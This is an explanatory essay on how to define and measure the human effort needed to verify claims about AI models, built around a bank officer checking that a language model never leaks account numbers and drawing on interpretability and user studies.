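# Measuring how much effort humans need to verify properties of AI models

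## What it means for a person to verify a property of a model

When a bank, hospital or public agency uses a machine-learning model, someone there has to decide whether to believe the supplier's claims about it. Verification means checking such a claim. Computers can do much of the checking, but a person still has to state the claim, read the test results or follow the argument, and decide whether to accept the claim. This can take a person anywhere from a few seconds to years of research, depending on the claim, the help they have and how sure they need to be.

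Take a bank that answers its customers through a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The model can look up customers' records. Its supplier claims that it never reveals an account number, and a compliance officer at the bank has to approve or reject that claim before launch. The claim is a *property* of the model: a statement about its behaviour or inner workings that is either true or false. The officer is the *reader*. An *explanation* is anything the supplier hands her to help with the check, such as a list of rules, a diagram, a written argument or a proof. *Verification* means checking in a way whose verdict depends on whether the property holds. An officer who would approve a leaking model as readily as a sound one has verified nothing, however long she spent on it. (She can err by accepting a false claim or by rejecting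 a true one, and any figure for her effort has to come with a rate for each.)

She also has to define whether "revealing the number" includes giving its last four digits, spelling it out in words, or reading it back to its owner.

### Every message, most messages, or the reason why

Read literally, "never" covers every message that any customer could send. A single leak would refute the claim, so no number of clean conversations can establish it. If the model reads text as word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 fragments. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, make the general point that engineers can almost never completely test a system for complex tasks, because nobody can list all the scenarios in which it may fail. The officer therefore needs an argument that covers whole classes of messages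 at once.

Such arguments exist for very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. Doing so took roughly 2^47 arithmetic operations per model and gave an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. The researchers then found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Using part of this understanding, they could treat inputs in groups and assume the worst about whatever they could not explain. The resulting proof took about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent. A still shorter proof guaranteed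 only 70.2 per cent. The guarantees were lower because the worst-case assumptions accumulated, not because the networks had become less accurate. Gross and colleagues name this accumulation as a key obstacle to the method.

Their guarantee takes account of every input, but it bounds average accuracy. A model with 99.92 per cent accuracy still gives wrong answers on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so such a guarantee would not support the word "never" in the bank example.

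The supplier may mean something weaker, such as that the model leaks a number in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which an officer can check by sampling. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance that 3,000 randomly drawn conversations would contain no leaks is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. An officer who finds no leaks in 3,000 conversations can therefore reject a rate of one in a thousand or higher at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even if the supplier's claim is true, a bank with a million conversations a month could still have hundreds of leaks.

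The calculation holds only if the sample resembles the conversations the model will actually have. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier scored 94.0 per cent on held-out posts from the same collection but 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same subjects, because it had relied on header words and other features peculiar to that collection. Mark Xu applies the same reasoning to catastrophic failures in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), where he says that good behaviour in one set of scenarios gives some confidence, but no guarantee, of good behaviour in others. At the bank, the worst case is a customer trying to extract a number, because that customer deliberately chooses unusual messages.

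The supplier may instead offer a reason, saying that before each reply the network recognises account numbers internally and suppresses them. Reading replies cannot settle whether this is true, since a model that withheld the numbers for some other reason would produce the same replies. The standard check is to intervene on the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the experimenters replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not been using the Texas feature to reach its answer, the swap would not have produced this change. The bank could run a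 similar test by disabling the part of the network that supposedly suppresses account numbers and then asking for one. If the model still withholds it, the supplier's explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Šekrst and Geld consider this the best available standard, with two reservations. The features belonged to a substitute network that imitates the original, and building the picture took a lot of human labour for each prompt. They are more sceptical of a less laborious method, the natural language autoencoder, in which one network describes an internal state in English and a second network rebuilds the state from the description. A description can contain enough information to rebuild the state and still be wrong about what the state does. So an officer who reads "the model is withholding an account number" has a hypothesis that someone must still test. Even confirming that the state suppresses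 the number would not establish that the model never reveals it, because the number might reach the reply by another route.

### Proving one thing and making many things checkable

Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that proving things about a system and making it understandable are closely related. He uses "verification" more narrowly than the definition above, for cases where a program proves or disproves a stated property, such as that a compiler translates a language correctly or that small changes to an image do not change a network's classification. By "transparency" he means the use of tools that make clear how a system works, such as publishing its source code or finding the inputs to which a neuron responds. He argues that, aside from aesthetic reasons, people make a system transparent so that some audience can learn about it. The audience learns only if its beliefs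 depend on the facts about the system, and an audience that forms its beliefs this way is verifying the system's properties.

A prover can be used only after someone has written the property down, and it settles only that property. Source code, or a good map of a network, makes many properties easier to check, including some that nobody had in mind at the outset. The reader notices something, states it as a property, checks it, and uses the result to decide what to check next. A proof that no reply contains a number from the accounts table would answer only the compliance officer's question. A map of how the network handles customer records would also help her find out whether it leaks addresses, but she would have to do the rest of the checking herself. For the account-number claim alone, the map could easily take her more hours than the proof.

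One commenter objected that Filan's examples show only that transparency *enables* verification. Filan replied that he had claimed only that the two are similar, and that verification also helps transparency, since anyone who has proved enough properties of a system has a picture of it. The objection matters for measuring effort because studying the map and using it to reach a verdict are separate tasks, and a study that times only the first will undercount the effort.

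In a later essay, *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan says he wants developers to be able to determine, before they deploy a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to, using facts they can obtain without running it. A commenter doubted that anyone could afford this. He roughly estimated that, after one group had worked on one network for several years, human labour already made up more than 99 per cent of the cost of an image classifier whose mechanism people understand. He estimated that even if the labour grew only in proportion to the size of the network, such a system would cost about a hundred times as much as an opaque one. Filan accepted that the task is hard and regards its feasibility as an open question.

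### Assurance, persuasion and faithfulness

An explanation can also change a reader's mind even if it has no connection to the facts. In a discussion of the goals of interpretability research (the study of how to make models understandable to people), Kirk, Gavenčiak and Böhm distinguish *assurance* of a property from *persuasion* of it. Assurance gives someone good grounds to believe that a model has the property, and its strongest form is formal proof. Persuasion aims only to make them believe it. They worry that a method may produce attractive pictures that seem to show sound reasoning but hardly depend on the model's parameters, and that nobody would notice without a proper test. They do not accuse researchers of pursuing persuasion on purpose.

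Some experiments support this worry. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed people's ages from photographs with the help of a model's prediction, and some also saw an image meant to explain the prediction. Those who saw strong explanations rated them 5.37 out of 7, while those who saw random ones rated them 4.71. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the model, even when it was wrong. This result does not rule out an effect, since the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a fall in trust of up to 1.48 years of age. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found that when the classifier was wrong, participants' confidence in it tended to rise with the amount of explanation they saw.

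To tell assurance from persuasion, an experimenter has to include false claims. The experimenter can give one group of officers a sound model and another group a leaking one, with the same style of explanation, and compare how often each group approves. If the approval rates match, the explanation is persuading the officers rather than giving them assurance.

The explanation itself may be part of the trouble. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does or computes. It differs from plausibility, also called "persuasiveness" in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Researchers have no single agreed test of faithfulness. One common measure is how far the model's score drops when the words that an explanation marks as important are deleted. Another is how much of the score remains when only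 those words are kept. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two measures, and a third in common use, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A supplier who calls an explanation faithful should therefore say which test they used.

*Simulatability* is whether a person can work out a model's output by hand. In the strict sense set out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a person given the input and the model's parameters can step through every calculation in reasonable time. A short checklist meets this standard, but a linear formula with thousands of terms does not, although people often call linear models interpretable. A very large decision tree is harder to classify, because a person may be able to follow one path quickly but can't take in the whole tree. Experimenters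 mostly use a looser version, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. The participant gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output.

Simulating a model and catching its errors are different skills. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants who saw models that behaved identically but differed in their number of input features and in whether their workings were visible. Participants were better at simulating a model when it had few features and they could see its workings. But seeing the workings made them worse at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake, apparently because they had too much information.

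### One reply and the whole model

Most experiments on human checking concern a single output. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a clear case, in which a person decides whether to accept one claim from a language model without access to its internals. The example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If a conflict exists, the check catches it with probability at least 1/J, regardless of the model's arguments, and repeated checks add to the evidence. The organiser learns about that schedule, but not whether the model usually produces good ones.

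Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. Their method, LIME, explains one prediction by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour near that input. They write that one such explanation is "not sufficient" for judging the whole model, so they select a varied set of predictions to explain, limited to the number a person is willing to read. Explaining several predictions can help people spot a bad model. In one experiment, they deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing explanations of the same predictions. The flaw was easy to spot, however, because anyone can recognise snow and the ten pictures included a wolf without snow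 and a husky with it, both misclassified.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made the task more like an audit. They asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on an irrelevant mark in the image, and only some participants were warned that such a mark might be present. Participants who were not warned gave defective models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested, so the explanations lowered their confidence but not enough for them to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only the kind of explanation that tests the model's reliance on a concept the user names in advance lowered the median to 2.

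Like the people who weren't given the warning, the compliance officer doesn't know which odd phrasing, if any, makes the model leak, and explanations of ordinary conversations may contain no trace of it. She can still estimate her reading time from a study that times people on single replies. At 20 seconds each, 3,000 replies would take nearly 17 hours, provided she stays as quick and accurate at the end as at the start. This is a usable first estimate for the claim about a rate, but the method doesn't work for the claim about every message because no set number of replies would be enough to verify it.

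## Defining verification effort

*Verification effort* is the least human work a given reader needs to check a given property, using a given explanation and given tools, while keeping two error rates within stated limits. The *false acceptance rate* is how often the reader accepts a false claim, and the *false rejection rate* is how often the reader rejects a true claim. A figure such as seventeen hours of reading therefore measures effort only if it is reported with the reliability of the resulting verdict.

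In symbols, suppose the reader could follow any of several procedures. Procedure p takes W(p) hours of human work on average and has false acceptance rate α(p) and false rejection rate β(p). For limits a and b,

effort = the smallest W(p) among all procedures with α(p) ≤ a and β(p) ≤ b.

If no procedure meets both error limits, the effort is infinite, and more hours will not help this reader with this explanation. Experimenters record how long readers took, but the readers may not have used the fastest procedure available to them. The recorded time is therefore an upper bound on the effort, but only if the readers kept within the error limits.

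### Why both error rates need a limit

Without the limits, the least work is zero, because the compliance officer can approve every model without checking it. In *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint on how much time AI assistance saves, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each receive the same AI-written brief. One compares it with the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst is 28 minutes faster but leaves the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

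A definition of verification effort needs limits on both false acceptance and false rejection, because a verifier who rejects every model never accepts a false claim. More generally, a verifier who ignores the evidence and accepts a fraction x of all claims has a false acceptance rate of x and a false rejection rate of 1 − x. These rates add up to 100 per cent, so a verifier has to examine the evidence only if the two limits add up to less than that.

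Financial auditors distinguish the same two errors. In *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, "incorrect rejection" means that a sample indicates a material misstatement where there is none. The standard links the risk of this error to the efficiency of the audit. In an earlier version, the PCAOB tells auditors to consider the allowable risk of incorrect acceptance when they decide how many items to sample, so the amount of work depends on how much risk is allowed.

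The officer's sample of 3,000 conversations limited only the risk of accepting a false claim. Suppose the supplier claims fewer than one leak in 1,000 conversations, and the real rate is one in 10,000. If the officer rejects the model at the first leak, she has a 26 per cent chance of rejecting it even though the claim is true. To keep each risk to about 5 per cent, she can read 6,300 conversations and accept the claim if she finds no more than two leaks. At 20 seconds each, that takes 35 hours, about twice as long as reading the original sample. A model that leaks in one conversation in 1,100 also satisfies the claim, but distinguishing it from one that leaks in one in 1,000 would take more than a million conversations. The officer therefore has to decide how far below the limit a model's leak rate must be before she counts rejecting it as an error to avoid.

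A reader can also lower one rate by letting the other rise. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that relies on an automated checker. In one illustration, the checker fails and the staff detect 21.5 per cent of errors while raising false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work. If the organisation tolerates false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work, detection rises to 50.6 per cent, although nobody has become more skilled. These percentages come from the model's parameters, not from tests of people, but real readers can make the same trade by becoming more suspicious.

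A single model either leaks or does not, so an error rate has to refer to some range of claims. If an experimenter includes only blatant leaks, readers will have a low false acceptance rate, but the bank will learn little about how well they catch subtle leaks. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter standard in their formal analysis of a reader with limited effort. Instead of averaging over claims, they bound the chance that the reader accepts any given false claim, whatever the language model answers. That standard suits a bank that suspects its supplier of hiding something. If the bank worries only about honest mistakes, it can use an average over typical models, which is easier to measure.

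### Time, reader and explanation

If effort did not matter, nearly every model would count as checkable. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, Bibal and Frénay (2016) follow an earlier thesis by Rüping in dividing interpretability into accuracy, understandability and efficiency, meaning the time a user has to grasp the model. They write that without efficiency, one could argue that a person could understand any model given infinite time. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, repeats the point but softens it to "almost any model". Reading ten billion parameters at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 317 years, and the reader would still not know what the parameters do together.

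Rüping included accuracy because anyone can produce a trivial hypothesis that is easy to understand but has no connection to the data. For example, the bank's supplier could write, "The model treats account numbers as confidential." The officer would understand this in a few seconds but be no better able to tell a leaking model from a sound one. To measure verification effort, an experimenter therefore has to time people until they reach a verdict on the property, and then score the verdict for accuracy.

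The reader and the explanation belong in the definition because the same claim can take one person minutes to verify and another weeks. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which concerns researchers who work with AI, argues that the time needed to evaluate a contribution depends on its novelty, the available evidence, the researcher's expertise and the consequences of relying on it. Nobody can estimate that time from the length of the text. The error limits in the definition account for the consequences, since a bank that would lose more from a leak will want a lower false acceptance rate.

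In Lijo's model of checking, there is no single figure for effort because the time needed depends on the limit set on missed errors. If a draft contains an error, the chance that the checker has not found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With κ at five minutes, the checker misses 45 per cent of errors after four minutes, 5 per cent after 15 and 1 per cent after 23. Each halving of the miss rate takes another three and a half minutes.

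The model can also be used to estimate when a checker should stop. Suppose one draft in ten is wrong, and an error takes ten minutes to repair if the checker finds it and ten hours if the checker misses it. The total time, including later repairs, is then lowest when the checker spends about 12 minutes on each draft. Lijo has no data from human checkers to support the curve, and he finds that the checking time doesn't follow this logarithmic rule under other plausible detection curves. The curve also assumes that a patient checker will eventually find any error, but an officer whose explanation omits the leaking part of the network could study that explanation forever without finding the leak.

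### Minutes, steps, judgments and money

Experiments most often measure verification effort in time. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants judged whether a language model's solution was correct. The researchers recorded whether each verdict was right and how long the participant spent on the solution, using time as a proxy for cognitive effort. Participants who called a solution wrong also had to identify the faulty step, which made lucky guesses easier to spot. Time is useful for comparing two explanations when their readers are similar, and managers need it to plan staffing, but it doesn't show whether the reader found the work easy or exhausting.

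Counting steps suits proofs and other arguments with a fixed structure, because anyone can count the steps before a reader has seen the argument. But steps differ in difficulty. Comparing two entries in a timetable is one step, and so is following a lemma that takes an afternoon. The count excludes steps that a computer carries out, so the 2^25 operations in the shorter proof by Gross and colleagues don't measure human effort.

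Counting human judgments makes sense when a computer does everything except answer certain questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which one powerful AI model proves a claim to a weaker verifier. It treats human judgment as an oracle, a source that the computation can query for answers. Some of its results hold only if a small fraction of wrong answers would not change the output. The count is useful when expert opinions are the scarce resource, but a ten-second opinion counts the same as a week's investigation. Zhang and colleagues also point out that some protocols of this kind define what is correct by the human judgments, so a person's mistake can never count toward the rate of false acceptances.

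A bank can add up a junior reviewer's time, an outside specialist's time and computing by converting them all to money. But the total then changes with salaries and computing prices even when the work stays the same. Lijo therefore keeps minutes and money in separate columns, arguing that the exchange rate depends on a context that a benchmark should not assume. Keeping them separate also prevents confusion between human and machine time. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers sent a language model 21 prompts to verify a mathematical result, and that its responses took a total of 12.5 hours. Those hours should be counted as computing time, except for any part that a person spent waiting with nothing else to do.

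### Two explanations for the same claim

In this invented example, the supplier offers the bank two explanations of the claim about account numbers. With explanation A, an officer reaches a verdict in 4 minutes, accepts 30 per cent of false claims and rejects 5 per cent of true ones. With explanation B, she needs 9 minutes, and both error rates are 5 per cent. The bank will tolerate a rate of at most 5 per cent for each kind of error.

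A is better if only time matters. But with one reader, A's false acceptance rate is above the limit, so the bank has to add readers. If the bank accepts a claim only when every reader does, and the readers' errors are independent, three readers will all accept a false claim with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. This takes 12 minutes of work, three more than B. It also raises the false rejection rate to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, because any one reader can reject a true claim.

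| Arrangement | Minutes of work | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one reader | 4 | 30% | 5% |
| A, two readers, both must accept | 8 | 9% | 9.8% |
| A, three readers, all must accept | 12 | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| A, three readers, majority decides | 12 | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| A, five readers, at least four must accept | 20 | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| B, one reader | 9 | 5% | 5% |

A majority vote among three readers meets the limit on false rejection but leaves false acceptance far too high. The smallest panel that meets both limits with A has five readers, at least four of whom must accept, and it needs 20 minutes. Under the bank's limits, A therefore requires more than twice as much effort as the other explanation, even though it takes less than half as long to read.

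Readers who work in turn can save some of this time by stopping once the outcome is certain. If all three must accept a claim, the average falls to 5.6 minutes for a false claim, because the first reader usually rejects it, but only to 11.4 minutes for a true one. An average taken over mostly false claims would therefore underestimate the time the panel will need for a bank whose suppliers are mostly honest.

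All these calculations assume independent errors, but readers of the same explanation may well make the same mistake. If 30 per cent of leaking models leak in a way that A doesn't mention, everyone who relies on A will accept those models, and a hundred readers will do no better than one. Now suppose A gives no sign of the leak in only 10 per cent of leaking models, and on the rest each reader errs independently, often enough to bring each reader's overall false acceptance rate to 30 per cent. If three readers must all accept a model, the false acceptance rate falls to 11 per cent, but adding more readers under the same rule can't bring it below 10 per cent.

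Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Si and others in which a language model's explanations helped people check facts faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Such an explanation is likely to mislead many readers into the same error. An experimenter can test this by giving several people the same false claims and counting how often they all accept them, instead of multiplying their individual error rates.

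The bank might still prefer a single reader with A if mistakes did little harm. Lijo's "break-even defect cost" is the point where the choice changes. If one claim in ten is false, A saves five minutes per claim but lets through 2.5 more false claims per hundred than B. Five minutes divided by 0.025 is 200 minutes, so A is better only if accepting a leaking model causes the bank less than three hours and 20 minutes of work, and it would surely cause more.

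### Making an explanation and using it

The reader's effort does not include the work of making A and B. That work and the reader's effort can move in opposite directions. *Managing Verification Debt* points out that an AI system can produce a derivation or a data analysis within moments, while a person may have to read the original sources or reproduce the result to check its reliability. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* describes using a model to find a counterexample in the theory of a learning algorithm. Asking models to criticise the proposed solution reduced false claims of correctness but did not catch every error. The paper concludes that the collaboration mostly shifted human effort from generating arguments to verifying them.

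A definition of verification effort must also separate the time a reader spends once from the time she spends on every check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers take 400 hours to draw a map of the bank's model. The officer then needs 20 hours to learn to read it and one hour to check each property. Alternatively, the engineers can write a separate proof for each property, which takes them 30 hours, and the officer needs two hours to check each one. For the account-number claim alone, the map takes 421 hours in total and the proof takes 32. The map takes less total time than the proofs if there are at least 14 properties to check. It saves the officer time only if there are at least 21.

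Her effort per property with the map is 20/n + 1 hours, where n is the number of properties she checks. An experimenter who starts the clock after training participants will measure only the one hour. That is the right figure for a specialist who checks models every week, but far too low for an officer who will use the map once. Each officer has to learn the map herself, but readers can share other work. If ten banks buy the same model, one group can write a precise definition of "revealing the number" for all of them, and one group can test the program that checks the proofs.

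### One officer, the bank or the developer

In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan writes that a method for making systems transparent has to reveal useful information to their developers but does not need to inform the general public, which makes the problem "easier but still difficult". He considers this enough because developers will presumably not deploy a catastrophically bad system, since a catastrophe would be bad for most people. He also considers the objection that systems should be transparent to everyone with a stake in them, and agrees that people should work on that. But he does not know how to achieve it without first making systems transparent to their developers, and he has ideas only about the easier problem.

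The argument depends on developers wanting to avoid the outcome as much as everyone else does. That is plausible for human extinction, which is Filan's concern, but less plausible for the bank's supplier, which may gain more from an early sale than it loses from a leak. If the bank relies on the supplier's own verdict, the officer has to check instead that the supplier looked competently and reported honestly, and the supplier's hours don't measure how much effort that takes.

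Mark Xu's essay *Transparency Trichotomy* treats search effort as something the inspector chooses. He writes that what people can learn by inspecting a network "depends on how hard you look", how well hidden the information is, and how efficiently their tools turn effort into information. If an officer finds nothing after an hour, this could mean that the model is sound or that an hour was too short. To tell which, she needs to know her false acceptance rate, which is how often an hour's search misses a real leak.

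A team can check more thoroughly than one person if its members can divide the work. Xu lists how easily human judgment can be distributed as one factor in whether a method will scale to larger networks. When the reader is a team, the effort is the sum of everyone's hours, including time spent briefing each other and settling disagreements. If three officers work side by side with explanation A and finish in four minutes, the bank still pays for 12 minutes of work.

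The number of people an institution assigns to checking is a poor guide to what it can verify. Gan and Gan give the example of peer review at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60 per cent and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32 per cent, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. Similarly, a bank could hire many people to read replies and still have only one who can judge whether a proof covers the right property.

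An institution's abilities also change over time. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies performed without AI, in which doctors found adenomas, a type of benign growth, in 28.4 per cent of procedures before AI assistance was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. If the bank's officers rely on an automated leak detector for a year, the bank should time them again without it before assuming that they can still check the model by hand in 35 hours.

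## Timing people and measuring their mental load

The most direct way to measure verification effort is to give people claims to check, time them and count their mistakes. Counting a computer's operations is easier, but it can't show whether a compliance officer would reach the right verdict. Two checks can take equally long even though one is much more tiring, so some experimenters also measure *cognitive load*, which is how much a person has to hold and process in mind at once.

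### Running a study

Suppose the bank wants to know how long its officers need to check the account-number claim with a new kind of explanation. The experimenter first specifies the property and the reader. The property might be that no reply ever contains more than four consecutive digits of an account number, and the reader might be a compliance officer with one day's training. Machine-learning students are easier to recruit, but their times would predict the officers' times poorly.

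The experimenter then needs models for which the claim is false. Engineers could build 20 sound models and 20 that leak, some blatantly and some only in response to unusual requests, and produce all 40 explanations by the same method. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) made half of the answers wrong so that participants could not learn to give the same verdict every time. If most of the bank's suppliers are honest, an even split could distort the measurement, because an officer who finds a leak in every second model may search harder than one who has just approved 30 models in a row.

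The number of false claims tested limits how precisely the experimenter can estimate the false acceptance rate. If readers correctly reject 59 false claims out of 59, the experimenter can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Establishing the same bound on the false rejection rate takes another 59 correct verdicts, on true claims. At nine minutes each, the 118 verdicts take nearly 18 hours, even if nobody makes a mistake. The calculation assumes that verdicts are independent. Verdicts from the same reader, or on the same model, tend to be right or wrong together, so a real study needs more of them.

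For each claim, the clock starts when the material appears and stops when the participant submits a verdict. Participants also need a reason to be careful, such as a bonus for each correct verdict. Narayanan and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them that accuracy came first and speed second, but a substantial proportion still rushed through to collect the payment. The bonus should be the same for true and false claims unless the bank wants to make readers more suspicious, because paying extra for every leak caught will also produce more false alarms.

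Some participants will get stuck. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, decided in advance that if a student made no progress on a programming task for ten minutes, a researcher could clarify the task or offer a hint, but could not provide any code. They used this rule four times, and in three of those cases the student still ran out of time. In a verification study, even a hint could reveal the verdict, so it is safer to let people stop and record that they did.

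Leaving out people who give up makes an explanation look better than it is. If eight officers finish in ten minutes on average and two give up after 30, the average time is ten minutes for those who finished but 14 for all ten. The average for all ten would have been higher if the two who gave up had continued until they reached a verdict.

The results should include the time taken, the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate and the number of people who gave up. The time should include minutes spent reaching wrong verdicts, because the bank pays for those too. Narayanan and colleagues plotted times for correct answers only, which is reasonable for comparing explanations but can misstate the total work.

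### Speed, practice and slow readers

Most people can finish sooner if they accept more mistakes. When Narayanan and colleagues tried time limits in their pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply, because participants preferred answering as time ran out to leaving a question blank. The main experiments had no time limit. Harder explanations then mostly made people slower and had little effect on accuracy, so the researchers could compare times directly.

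An experimenter can also fix the time allowed and compare error rates. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) mentions that a real application might need to measure the false positive rate after at most two minutes of thought. An experimenter could give separate groups two, five and ten minutes, then compare their false positive and false negative rates to see how much the extra time improves accuracy.

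People also get faster with practice. If every officer used explanation A first and B second, they would be faster with B partly because they had practiced on A. Narayanan and colleagues gave participants a tutorial and practice questions, randomized the question order for each person, and asked only 10 or 12 questions to avoid tiring them. Random order spreads the effect of practice evenly over the explanations but does not remove it. A bank whose officers check one model a year should look at the times for the first few questions, while a firm of specialists should look at the last few.

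A few very slow people can raise the average time well above what is typical. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, students working without AI took an average of 8.8 minutes on the second of three tasks, but half of them finished within the median of 6.4 minutes. A budget for 100 such tasks based on the median would allow less than 11 hours for work that takes nearly 15. The mean is the right figure for a budget, but in a small study it may depend heavily on one person. If 19 people take four minutes and one takes 80, the mean is 7.8 minutes.

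A participant who takes a long time to answer may be thinking hard or may have been interrupted. Lage and colleagues dropped six participants who took more than five minutes on a single question, assuming they had been distracted. This rule is defensible if the experimenter sets it beforehand and the questions normally take well under a minute or two. In a difficult audit, it could remove the people who found the explanation hard. Experimenters can avoid deciding whom to exclude by reporting the median, the mean and the time by which 90% of participants had finished.

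### What slows a reader down

Narayanan and colleagues wanted to know which features of an explanation make it slow to check. Participants saw facts about an alien, a recommendation from a supposed machine-learning system, and a list of rules explaining the recommendation. They had to say whether the recommendation fitted the facts and the rules. The system recommended food in one version and medicine in the other. The researchers chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

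In one question, it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. Under the first rule, checking the news or coughing counts as "windy". Under the last rule, a windy weekend calls for fruit and grains, which the system has recommended, so the recommendation fits. A dictionary on the screen lists which foods count as grains.

The researchers wrote the rules themselves and varied one aspect at a time. In the experiments on size, the explanation had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and each output clause (the part of a rule that gives the recommendation) had 2 or 5 terms. Other experiments introduced between one and five new concepts, such as "windy", or repeated the input conditions between one and five times. The researchers ran each of these three kinds of experiment in two domains, with 100 participants per experiment and 600 in total. They analysed data from 452 participants, excluding those who failed the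 practice questions and one person who spent more than ten minutes on a question.

Each extra line in an explanation added 3.8 seconds to the time people took to check it in the food version and 3.3 seconds in the medical one. Each new concept added 8.4 seconds for food and 4.6 for medicine. Each extra term in an output clause and each repetition of a condition added less, between 1 and 2.5 seconds.

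Participants were 15.3 seconds faster in the food version, and 11.8 seconds faster in the medical one, when the rules spelled out "checking the news or coughing" wherever it applied instead of defining it once as "windy". This surprised the researchers, who had expected the definition to help. A definition adds a line and makes the reader move between lines, but the researchers thought the effect was larger than an extra line would explain.

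Participants also rated each explanation from one to ten. They rated ten-line explanations about 1.4 points lower than two-line ones. They rated explanations 0.3 to 0.4 points higher when conditions were spelled out in place, but this difference is too uncertain to rely on, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

These experiments come close to measuring verification effort on a small scale, but the researchers reported overall accuracy without separating false acceptances from false rejections. The analysis also excluded a quarter of the participants, nearly all because they failed the practice questions, so the times come from people who could already do the task.

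### Verifying, predicting and asking "what if"

Lage and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the first study, repeated the experiments with three kinds of question. The verification question was much as before, while the simulation question asked participants to work out a suitable recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual question, one of the facts about the alien changed, and participants said whether this affected the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation. The researchers recruited 900 people but excluded all but 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions, which now covered all three tasks.

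Participants answered simulation questions fastest. Verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer, depending on the experiment, and counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer and led to more mistakes. One possible reason participants produced answers faster than they checked them is that simulation questions required only categories such as grains, while verification questions included particular foods that participants had to look up. Each verification question also came just before a simulation question, so practice may have helped slightly with the simulation question. Practice can't explain the slow counterfactual answers, because those questions came last in each set of three.

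| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, medicine | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 s | +3.3 s | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each output clause | +1.3 s | +1.7 s | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +8.4 s | +4.6 s | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts spelled out in place, not named | −15.3 s | −11.8 s | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
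| One more repetition of the input conditions | +2.4 s | +2.1 s | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

Both studies found that new concepts slow people down and that naming the concepts slows them further. But each extra line added about three times as much time in the first study as in the second, even though the materials were similar. The second study's figures are averages over three kinds of question, which may explain some of the difference. So there is reason not to assume that three or four seconds per line holds for other explanations, let alone other readers.

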